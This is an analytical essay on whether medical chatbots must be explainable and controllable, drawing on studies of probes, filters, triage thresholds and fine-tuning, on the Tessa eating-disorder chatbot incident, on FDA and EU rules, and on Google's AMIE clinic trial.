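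Using interpretability methods to flag hazards may be more realistic than using them to explain answers. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general model, on 400 cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as an overdose or an obstetric emergency. The model's written answers caught 45% of the hazards, or 73% when the researchers read the answers with a better method. A linear probe of the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They conclude that the model had nearly perfect internal knowledge of the hazards but failed to act on it.

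That conclusion goes too far, because an AUROC is not a share of hazards caught and the two figures are not directly comparable. The cases also came from two sources. Physicians invented 132 of the 144 hazardous ones, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only whether a physician had written the case would have an AUROC of about 0.83, so part of the actual probe's success may reflect writing style.

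Even a good probe doesn't correct the answer. Basu and colleagues tried four ways of using internal information to correct missed hazards. The most successful corrected 19 of 79 but spoiled 4 of the 65 answers in which the model had caught the hazard. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of failures in medical reasoning, reports the same pattern. Basu and colleagues suggest leaving the model unchanged and using the probe to refer doubtful cases to a person. A nurse would then see a flag beside the conversation about the cough, but not which words had triggered it. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which a clinic doesn't get with a closed commercial model.

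## What it means to control a medical chatbot

A clinic may know why its chatbot asked about a child's breathing and still be unable to make it ask something else. Controllability covers several abilities, and a chatbot may have only some of them, so it makes sense to test each one separately.

### Six abilities and how to test them

Suppose a clinic offers parents a chatbot, and the parent of the child with the cough and three-day fever writes to it. The table lists six things the clinic might want to be able to do, with a test for each. The clinic's rules are only illustrations.

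| Ability | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce a prohibition | The chatbot never recommends aspirin for a child | Ask about aspirin in hundreds of ways, including as an insistent parent late in a long conversation, and count the replies that recommend it |
| Guarantee required questions | The chatbot asks about breathing and drinking before it gives any advice | Run many conversations, including some in which the parent changes the subject, and count those that reach advice without both questions |
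| Change one piece of advice everywhere | "See a doctor if the fever lasts five days" becomes "three days" | Repeat old conversations after the change. The new limit should replace the old one wherever it appeared, and nothing else should change |
| Choose how cautious the system is | The clinic accepts more unnecessary hospital visits to miss fewer cases of pneumonia | Change the setting in steps and check that referrals rise by about the predicted amount |
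| Make it stop or refer | If the child's lips turn blue, the chatbot stops asking questions and tells the parent to call an ambulance | Mention the blue lips at different points in the conversation and check the very next reply |
| Get the same behaviour again | The same messages lead to the same advice tonight and next month | Send one conversation ten times, then again after every software update |

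Passing such a test doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will always follow the rule. If a chatbot breaks a rule in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* test conversations reveal no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, this is about 5%. A clinic that sees no failures in 300 tests can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but at 10,000 conversations a month there could still be nearly a hundred failures each month. A guarantee is possible if the chatbot can only send replies from a written list, because someone can read the list and be certain that it doesn't mention aspirin.

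### Control, accuracy and supervision

These tests don't measure whether the clinic's rules are good. If a clinic tells its chatbot to send every child with a cough to hospital and the chatbot does so, the clinic controls it, even though most of those visits are unnecessary. A chatbot that usually gives good advice is not under the clinic's control if nobody there can change that advice.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated the two properties in emergency triage, the decision about who needs emergency care. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed such care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. Suppose missing an emergency is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Sending a patient home then has an expected cost of *p* × *r*, where *p* is the probability of an emergency, and referring the patient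 has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Referral is the cheaper choice whenever

$$p > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

The threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, with a ratio of 10, and 50% with a ratio of 1. Two doctors may agree that the coughing child has a 20% chance of needing emergency care and still disagree about referral, because one uses a ratio of 10 and the other a ratio of 1.

Yamin and colleagues took their cases from an earlier study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer service. In that study, the service caught only 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to emergency care. But the models Yamin and colleagues tested, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly runs the service, were good at ranking patients by risk, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught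 rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Much of the failure therefore came from too little caution rather than a lack of medical knowledge. Lowering the threshold for referral would normally increase unnecessary referrals too, so the model's original recommendations were probably also inconsistent with its own probability estimates.

When no ratio was stated, the models behaved as if they used quite different ones, which a clinic could not have predicted. GPT and DeepSeek models mostly followed a stated ratio closely when they reasoned before answering. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but by less than requested, and GPT-5-mini without reasoning hardly changed. A clinic can also apply the threshold outside the model. The evidence on missed emergencies is narrow because the 64 clear emergencies are 16 versions of each of only four original cases.

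Human supervision is also different from control. A doctor who reads every draft can stop a recommendation of aspirin from reaching the parent, but the chatbot may write the same draft again. Some systems combine supervision with control. In Google's g-AMIE, for example, a guardrail withholds individual medical advice until a doctor has reviewed the case.

### Why imitation makes control hard

In a model trained on recorded consultations, a single set of parameters determines what it asks, when it stops asking and what it says. A clinic therefore can't adjust one of these behaviors without risking a change in the others.

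Suppose some doctors in the training transcripts recommended aspirin for feverish children, and the model learns to do the same. Developers can delete those consultations, but training still doesn't rule out the reply, and the model may learn it from consultations with adults. Even rare errors matter when the model draws its words at random. If it recommends aspirin in one conversation in a thousand, the chance that it does so at least once in a thousand conversations is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

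A chatbot trained to imitate doctors can also omit required questions. If doctors asked about drinking in 60% of comparable consultations, a model that imitated them perfectly would omit the question in 40% of such consultations. Some of the doctors who didn't ask may have already known the answer, but the model doesn't have that information.

No single parameter holds the five-day limit on fever either. To change it, developers would have to correct every transcript that mentions it and retrain the model, which could alter unrelated replies. Researchers have tried to avoid this through knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, argue that medicine is a demanding case because the model must apply the new fact in new situations as well as repeat it. They found that edits worked better when the target was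 the model's own written rationale for the new fact.

A chatbot trained to imitate doctors also learns the average caution of the doctors in its data, and the clinic has no setting to raise or lower it. It learns to end a consultation where doctors stopped typing, though they may have stopped only because the parent went offline. Developers can make its replies repeatable by always selecting the most probable token, but a slight change in the parent's wording or another round of training may still lead to a different reply.

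### Curai's approved replies

In 2019, Shleifer and colleagues tried to regain some control by having a model choose from 187 stored replies instead of writing its own. They developed this classifier at the online care company Curai. To create the list of replies, software gathered similar messages from doctors in 100,000 consultations into about 40,000 clusters. One person then spent three hours sorting the 3,000 most common clusters into groups of messages with the same purpose. For example, "How long have you had the symptoms?" and "When did the symptoms start?" shared a group. About 90% of the doctors' messages fell outside these groups.

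The three hours of sorting greatly reduced bad replies. In a check on 100 conversations, experts judged 11% of the suggested replies to be bad, compared with 38% when 20 minutes of sorting had produced only 40 groups and 34% when software had formed nearly 900 groups without human help.

The doctors' full ratings of the suggestions in the 775 test conversations were as follows.

| Rating of the suggestion | Free generation | Approved replies |
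|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the doctor's reply | 56% | 71% |
| Different but better | 1% | 6% |
| Different but equally good | 25% | 11% |
| Worse | 18% | 12% |

With this many conversations, chance is unlikely to explain the six-point difference in worse replies. In this setting, restricting the system to a short list improved the average suggestion. But doctors' messages include many courtesies, which a fixed list handles easily. Shleifer and colleagues illustrate equivalent replies with two ways to say "take care". The ratings don't separate such messages from difficult clinical ones.

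The classifier also gives each group a probability, so the system can withhold suggestions when its highest probability is low. When it made suggestions only for the half of cases where this probability was greatest, the share of bad replies fell from 11% to below 2%. This gives the clinic a simple way to trade coverage, the share of cases in which the system answers, for reliability. But the probability reflects how well a reply fits the conversation, not how ill the child is. Withholding a suggestion also caused little trouble in this experiment because a doctor was present to write the reply. A chatbot that talks to parents directly would need somewhere to refer them when it didn't answer.

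Curai's design satisfies some of the six tests almost perfectly. It gives editors strong control over what the system can say, since they can read all 187 texts, remove every recommendation of aspirin and correct every mention of the five-day limit without retraining anything. But control over when the system says each text is weak, because nothing makes the classifier choose the question about breathing before advice on home care.

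Curai's design offers control without interpretability, because the choice among the replies remains opaque. Basu and colleagues found the opposite in two models, which had readable labels that could not be used to steer them reliably. The first, Steerling-8B, is a language model that routes its calculations through 33,732 labelled medical concepts, which people can inspect and adjust. Suppressing the concepts most relevant to each case corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second model, they identified 3,695 internal features associated with hazards and strengthened the top 20, but this corrected no missed hazards and spoiled no correct detections. That result may partly reflect a poor autoencoder, which had learned the features from only 400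 cases.

### Instructions

A clinic can instruct a general language model to "never recommend aspirin for a child" and "ask about breathing and drinking first," and the model will usually comply. But instructions only change how likely each reply is, so the model could still recommend aspirin for a child.

Even a vague instruction can change how a medical chatbot responds. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models the information that patients had disclosed up to a certain point. GPT-5.5 then classified each response as asking for missing information, advising self-care, or recommending non-urgent or urgent care. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented improved the overall scores of ten of the 11 models. In cases that required a question first, the share of responses that asked one rose from 19.0% to 33.5%. But in cases where self-care was the right advice,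 the share that recommended it fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. The instruction did not mention missing information, and its request for brevity and action may even have discouraged questions, so a clinic that wrote out its required questions would probably do better.

However, more detail is not always enough. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 7,458 cases with the complete clinical guideline in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision in 75.4% of cases when it received a summary with all the patient's details. This fell to 45.4% when it had to ask for them one question at a time, which was still the best result of any model. GPT-5.4 fell from 63.1% to 23.7%, partly because it failed to complete about a quarter of the conversations in the required format.

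They also measured how far each model strayed from the guideline's sequence of steps:

$$\text{PCC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1 - C_{i_k,j_k}\right)$$

The pathway consistency cost (PCC) compares the guideline's steps with the model's. Software pairs the two sequences in the way that gives the lowest total cost while preserving their order. *K* is the number of pairs, and *C* is the agreement between paired guideline step *i* and model step *j*, on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect match scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.32 with the full summary and 0.56 when it had to ask questions. The measure is somewhat strict about order, since a doctor might reasonably ask about drinking before breathing. But the drop in correct decisions doesn't depend on the order of the questions.

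Models can break prohibitions during long conversations. For *MedMT-Bench*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 medical conversations, averaging 22 rounds, in which the model had to follow instructions about its role and limits. In 63 of them, the user disputed the model's answers or asked for something the instructions ruled out. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the seven leading models tested, handling 68% of these correctly, while GPT-5 handled 57%. In another 41 conversations, some earlier text violated the instructions. Models tended to copy the violation, and the best two scored 61%. A chatbot that recommends aspirin once despite a prohibition may therefore be more likely to do so again. These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the editors kept questions that several models had failed, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

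In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines to test how models change their advice. They gave 14 models each old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the revision in 98.0% of cases but incorporated it fully in only 77.9%. In the clinic's case, a model might mention the new three-day limit but leave out that it applies only to children above a certain age.

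Many of the omissions were harmless, since 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses were clinically correct. Omissions can matter more in a weaker model. Two clinicians reviewed 300 responses from the small model Qwen3-4B and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong. Adding an instruction to prioritize the revised evidence reduced the share of this model's responses that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share that fully incorporated the revised evidence hardly changed (58.5% to 59.3%). A clinic could also leave the old recommendation out of the prompt, which might prevent some of these errors, but the experiment did not test this.

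Instructions can make a model more repeatable as well. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) ran 50 telephone triage cases through GPT-5.2 ten times each and recorded which of five urgency levels it chose. With general instructions only, the level varied between runs in 20% of the cases. This fell to 12% when the prompt contained the relevant nursing guideline, and to 6% when the model answered the guideline's questions separately and a fixed rule converted the answers into an urgency level. Repeatable answers can still be wrong. With general instructions only, the model chose the wrong level on all ten runs in 12 of the 50 cases.

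A chatbot's average accuracy can also stay stable while its answers for individual patients change. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that one model's accuracy varied by only about 0.3 percentage points across three runs, but that it chose the same answer every time for only 1,249 of the 1,273 questions. Several other models repeated all their answers exactly. Even with a model that does this, a clinic that uses a company's online service depends on that company to keep the same version available. Yamin and colleagues could not rerun the original test of ChatGPT Health because the version tested was no longer publicly accessible.

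### Further training

Developers can also train a model further on examples of the behaviour they want. The clinic's rules then become part of the weights and take up no space in the instructions. But, as with imitation, training for one purpose can change the model's behaviour elsewhere.

In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) sent models 1,100 dangerous medical requests that called for a refusal or a safe alternative. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general model, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. One version with further medical training gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, and another to 4.8%. Medical training can therefore severely weaken a model's earlier safety training, but it doesn't always. The versions differ in both their data and their training methods, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible. A developer who trains a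 model to give better advice about coughs needs to test again whether it still obeys the prohibition on aspirin.

### Filters

A filter, or guardrail, is a separate program that checks the patient's message before the model answers, or the reply before the patient sees it. Because a filter leaves the model unchanged, a clinic can add one to a commercial model without access to its weights. The usual difficulty is blocking dangerous content without also blocking harmless content. In Li and colleagues' tests, Llama-Guard-3-1B caught 98.6% of the dangerous requests but also blocked 7.4% of harmless clinical questions. OpenAI's moderation filter blocked only 0.2% of the harmless questions but missed more than half of the dangerous requests.

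Blocking a request can also remove a useful answer. When Li and colleagues placed Llama-Guard-3-1B in front of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the score for safe help, such as directing the person to a doctor, fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. The chatbot had usually offered such help along with its refusals, but now it mostly just refused. This would be a poor result for a parent who asks about a dangerous dose because their child has already swallowed the tablets.

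A filter may also lack the facts it needs. Ibuprofen is safe for many patients but dangerous for some with kidney disease, and a sentence recommending it is the same for both groups. In *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters could use such facts. They created 5,001 cases, each with a prescription and a patient profile of 20 items, such as age, allergies and kidney function. Before special training, removing the profile hardly affected the filters' accuracy. The researchers then used example cases to train the filters to write out a check of the patient's details for 17 types of risk before giving a verdict. The results below are for medicines that did not appear in the training cases.

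| Filter | Unsafe prescriptions caught, before → after training | Safe prescriptions wrongly flagged, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 70.7% → 96.3% | 13.7% → 12.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 86.5% → 96.6% | 28.0% → 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 93.4% → 96.0% | 60.9% → 12.9% |

The trained filters still missed about one in 27 unsafe prescriptions and wrongly flagged more than a tenth of the safe ones. They also had complete profiles, whereas a chatbot talking to a parent knows about the child's kidneys only if it has asked. How well a filter enforces a prohibition may therefore depend on whether the chatbot asks the required questions. A filter that blocks advice until the chatbot has asked about breathing would also have to track which questions the parent has answered, and that record is a small dialogue state.

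Of the three remedies, instructions are the easiest to change and can affect all six abilities, but they aren't certain to work for any of them. Further training can establish a behaviour more firmly, though the developer then has to repeat every test. Filters work best for prohibitions that depend only on the words of a reply. A clinic can use all three together, but they may fail on the same case. For example, both the model and the filter could fail to recognise blue lips if a patient describes them in an unusual way.

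### Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered free of charge from February 2022 to help prevent eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the researchers who built Tessa restricted it to a limited number of prewritten replies because they thought AI was not ready for these patients. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said that by design "it couldn't go off the rails". According to a WIRED report in the AI Incident Database, Tessa built on a 2021 study in which a chatbot reduced women's concerns about weight and body shape.

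Michiel Rauws, founder of Cass, the company that operated the service, told reporters that a systems upgrade in 2022 had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature, so Tessa could compose new replies. He said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Another report in the AI Incident Database quotes an earlier assurance that Tessa was "running a program and isn't learning as it goes".

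In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public reports that Tessa soon told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, and advised her to eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and maintain a deficit of 500 to 1,000. This advice may be ordinary for other users, but it can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA disabled Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots. The shutdown came less than a week after news of NEDA's plan to replace its human helpline staff with the chatbot (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*).

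Michigan Public attributes the dieting advice to the generative feature. This is plausible, since Thompson said the eating disorder experts would never have scripted such content. But the accounts come from organisations that blamed each other, and the reports include no log showing which part of Tessa produced the replies. Scripted text may also have caused an earlier problem. In October 2022, Tessa advised the head of another eating disorder charity to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Rauws said this came from prewritten text, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. The passage was removed quickly after the complaint, as one would expect with a stored reply, but a fixed script had not guaranteed good advice.

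According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Rauws also said that Tessa had many guardrails, kept to specific topics and told users to consult a professional. Tessa still gave Maxwell dieting advice, perhaps because it had to discuss weight and food. A filter would have needed to take into account who was asking, just as a filter on ibuprofen advice would need to take into account whether the user has kidney disease.

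The dispute also raises the question of who has control. Cass could change how Tessa produced its replies. NEDA, which recommended the chatbot to patients, could withdraw it within a day but said it did not know that the system had changed. If NEDA had run the same test conversations after every update, it might have noticed the new replies months earlier. After shutting Tessa down, Thompson was still waiting for Cass to explain how the advice had entered what she called "a closed program".

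## Whether clinical use requires explanation and control

The fourth premise of the argument against end-to-end chatbots is that nobody should offer patients a chatbot they can't both explain and control. Cases like Tessa's make this plausible, but a chatbot that takes notes before an appointment may need much less explanation and control than one that delivers treatment.

### Four uses of a chatbot

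Suppose the clinic uses its chatbot only to collect a history before the coughing child's appointment. The doctor receives a summary and can ask the parent again about anything odd, so it hardly matters why the chatbot asked about breathing before it asked about drinking. The clinic does need to know that the chatbot asks about both, because a hurried doctor may not notice a missing answer.

If the chatbot advises a doctor, for example by putting pneumonia at the top of a list of diagnoses, the doctor needs reasons to agree or disagree. The relevant guideline and the findings that point to pneumonia would usually be enough. The doctor can also ignore a bad suggestion, so the clinic can accept weaker control over the chatbot than it would need if a parent read the list without a doctor.

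Such reasons are less useful to parents, because many can't tell a good argument for staying at home from a bad one. The child's safety then depends mostly on control, for example on ensuring that the chatbot refers every child with a red-flag symptom (one that may signal a dangerous condition). Even accurate advice may not help. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes an experiment in which Bean and colleagues randomly assigned adults to use either a language model or their usual resources to decide what care to seek in common medical scenarios. The models could name the likely diagnoses, but the people who used them made no better decisions than the others.

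In therapy, the conversation is itself the treatment, and harm can build up over weeks without any single reply looking wrong. A list of forbidden sentences is not enough to prevent this, as the chatbot Tessa's dieting advice showed. Explanations of the model's replies don't prevent it either, because a therapist would need to know how the patient is responding more than why the model chose a phrase.

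Operators of existing systems have mostly dealt with these risks through supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes several examples. Physicians rate every reply from Mo, a chatbot run by the French insurer Alan, within 15 minutes. Staff monitor all replies from Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and contact the patient if a reply is inappropriate. Hippocratic AI's agents hand over to nurses and do only low-risk tasks that involve no diagnosis.

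### What US law requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software with a medical purpose as a medical device, but the law exempts some software that advises health professionals. The exemption has four conditions. The fourth, quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the software must let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and must not be intended as the main basis for a decision.

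Software that fails this condition is still legal. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that FDA treats it as a device, so its maker has to follow the device rules. For riskier products, these include submitting evidence to the agency before sale. Under US law, makers of software for clinicians can therefore either let the clinician check each recommendation or go through device regulation.

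A chatbot for parents can't qualify for the exemption, which covers only advice to health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the January guidance on the exemption, confirms that the agency's existing policies apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

In the same guidance, FDA links the fourth condition to time pressure, reasoning that a clinician may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation when the decision is time-critical. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency has not settled which decisions count as time-critical, and the guidance does not address AI. It is therefore unclear how the condition applies to a language model. A doctor can check the findings and the guideline that the model cites, but the audits of written reasoning give little assurance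 that the model used them to reach its recommendation.

FDA has not yet adopted separate rules for generative devices. It describes its current thinking in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that is not guidance and changes no policy. The most detailed account is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that has lobbied for some of the same ideas. FDA would rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care would rank high even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. Functions for patients may rank higher than the same functions for clinicians because patients can't check the output.

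The agency suggests testing such devices somewhat like physicians, who also can't be tested on every case they might meet. The tests would cover ten areas, including recognising emergencies, staying within the intended scope when a user pushes against it, and giving consistent answers to repeated or reworded questions. Sending everyone to hospital would also count as a failure. None of the ten areas in Innolitics' list requires the system to explain how it computed an answer, but several closely match the tests of control described earlier. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* adds that the tests would apply to the final product as users receive it, because results for the underlying model alone would not be enough.

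This may change. The comment period ended in October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 submissions with widely differing advice. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* says some of the ideas for monitoring devices after sale may also require new legal powers.

FDA has cleared UpDoc, a diabetes app that patients can talk to. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that a fixed algorithm calculates insulin adjustments under a plan the patient's doctor defines, and the language model only handles the conversation. The clearance doesn't show that FDA would accept a language model that makes the clinical decision itself.

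### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body. The device industry wanted lawmakers to place the AI requirements within existing medical device law instead, but MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) confirms that lawmakers did not do so.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as clinics, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), override its output and stop it. Article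 12 requires automatic logs, which would help an investigator reconstruct what happened when a parent received bad advice.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table gives the dates as they stand in December 2026.

| Duty | Systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | All chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
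| Mark generated text so that software can recognise it | New systems | 2 August 2026 |
| The same marking duty | Systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | High-risk medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

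A chatbot already on the market when the high-risk duties begin has to meet them only after a significant change to its design. Whether it has to meet them may therefore depend on whether a new version of its underlying language model counts as such a change. The Commission can limit individual duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where medical device law already gives equal protection. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

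Article 13 requires that the clinic be given information, but not the parent. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, but only for uses listed in Annex III. A parent could perhaps invoke it over an emergency triage system, but not over an ordinary medical device. EU and US rules also both depend on a product's intended purpose. A general chatbot may therefore fall outside these medical rules if its maker doesn't offer it for a medical purpose, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

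### Reasons to require both

Chen and colleagues gave no argument for the premise in 2022, but others have. One argument is that reading a model can reveal faults that testing might miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) gives the best-known example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One of them, a readable, rule-based model, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals gave these patients intensive care at once, but a doctor who relied on it might have sent them home.

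In a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, a rule-based model learned that asthma lowered the risk, because patients with asthma had received intensive care. A neural network was more accurate, but the team decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody could see. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the problem, since the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care. Caruana and colleagues later built readable models in which an expert could find the asthma effect and remove it. However, these models worked from a table of patient data, and a chatbot that processes free text has no single asthma entry to delete.

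A second argument concerns consent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that doctors who rely on opaque systems can't give patients the understanding they need to weigh a recommendation against their own values. This objection is serious if the system chooses between, say, surgery and years of medication, but weaker if the doctor can give independent medical reasons for each option. Patients also agree to take drugs based on known risks and benefits, without learning how the drugs work.

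Patients may want more practical information. Fewer than half of those who used AMIE, the Google system that Brodeur and colleagues studied, felt that it appeared honest or would keep their information confidential. In interviews, participants asked for clearer information about safety limits and how their data reached the doctor. Only 20 people took part in the interviews, and nobody had asked them to choose a treatment based on the chatbot's advice.

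A doctor can't fairly be held responsible for advice they had no way to check. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have told the FDA that developers should be accountable for the safety and performance of generative devices because they are best equipped to evaluate them. An injured patient could then hold someone responsible even if nobody could explain the error. A court can already find a drug company liable for harm without knowing exactly how the drug caused it. But a company can be expected to prevent the next injury only if it can change or withdraw its product, so accountability depends more directly on control than on explanation.

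The need to correct faults is the part of the premise that is hardest to dispute. If a chatbot tells one parent that a breathless child can wait until morning, it may tell hundreds of others the same thing before anyone notices. The operator must be able to stop that advice everywhere and check that it doesn't return. An explanation would make the repair easier, but editors can replace bad advice without knowing why a model selected it, as they could with Curai's approved replies.

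### Reasons to doubt the premise

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), by the philosopher Alex John London, makes the best-known case against requiring explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium treats bipolar disorder is still uncertain. Medical theories have also led doctors to use treatments that trials later showed to be useless or harmful. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing of accuracy matters more than an explanation. A rule that favoured explainable systems over more accurate ones could lead to more deaths.

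The comparison with drugs has a weak point, because a lithium tablet is the same in every trial and pharmacy, while a chatbot can change whenever its developer updates the model, and each patient's words present it with a new situation. Brodeur and colleagues had to replace the model behind AMIE halfway through their study because it had become too slow. London partly anticipates this problem by proposing that regulators restrict each system to the tasks it has been tested on. That restriction works only if somebody can keep the chatbot within its task and stop it from changing unnoticed. His argument therefore weakens the case for requiring explanation, but much of the case for requiring control remains.

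Doctors can't fully explain their own judgments either. An experienced paediatrician may sense that a child is seriously ill before being able to say why. Brodeur and colleagues cite studies in which physicians' confidence was unrelated to the accuracy of their diagnoses. Medicine manages this through training, licensing and second opinions, and the FDA proposes a similar approach for chatbots in its discussion paper.

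Defenders of the premise can reply that a colleague can question the paediatrician, who has examined the child and may lose a licence for serious negligence. A fault in a widely used chatbot also affects everyone who describes the same symptoms, while a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients. This is a good reason to hold chatbots to a stricter standard, but it doesn't show that an explanation is the best way to meet it, because wider testing would also reveal many shared faults.

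Explanations can also do harm by making people too confident. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that current methods can't reassure a doctor that a particular prediction is right. They recommend thorough validation instead, though they accept that explanations can help developers find faults. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also argues that explanations added afterwards can mislead, but she concludes that developers should instead use models that people can understand from the start. She argues that these are often just as accurate.

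Rudin's evidence comes mainly from tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous admissions. A conversation has no such columns unless a component such as a dialogue state creates them. Her argument therefore supports structured policies only if the component that fills in the state is reliable.

Brodeur and colleagues examined AMIE's reasoning text, which listed possible diagnoses with probabilities after each turn. The system's confidence rose during each conversation but was not associated with better diagnoses. They infer that showing physicians this text is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. The clinic's doctors never received the text, partly because it was too long to read before an appointment. A doctor might also use it to spot a symptom that AMIE had misunderstood, without relying on the probabilities.

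These arguments support the need for control more strongly than the need for explanation. When a chatbot takes histories or advises a clinician, a checkable medical reason or good test results for the chatbot can often replace an account of how the model works. Control is much harder to replace when a chatbot advises patients directly or treats them, because nobody else may be there to catch a mistake.

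### AMIE in a Boston clinic

The study by Brodeur and colleagues shows how a clinic can use a model whose workings it can't explain. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, without additional medical training. It generated each question from the possible diagnoses and the information still missing, rather than from a fixed list. It was not a purely end-to-end system, because its instructions guided it through five phases and it kept an updated summary of the patient.

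The study took place from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study. Of 114 adults who began a text conversation with AMIE, 100 completed it. All had an urgent care appointment within five days, and 98 attended. Before the visit, the clinic sent their doctor or nurse practitioner the transcript and a summary, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

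A physician watched every patient's conversation with AMIE live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop it if someone was at immediate risk of harm, if the patient became very distressed by the AI or asked to stop, or if the conversation itself could cause clinical harm. No conversation met these criteria, but supervisors spoke to patients about the content on three occasions. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, another clarified when to seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE after it referred to a past operation as upcoming.

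Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed each patient's records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis, or something very close to it, first in 56% of cases, among the first three in 75%, and among the first seven in 90%.

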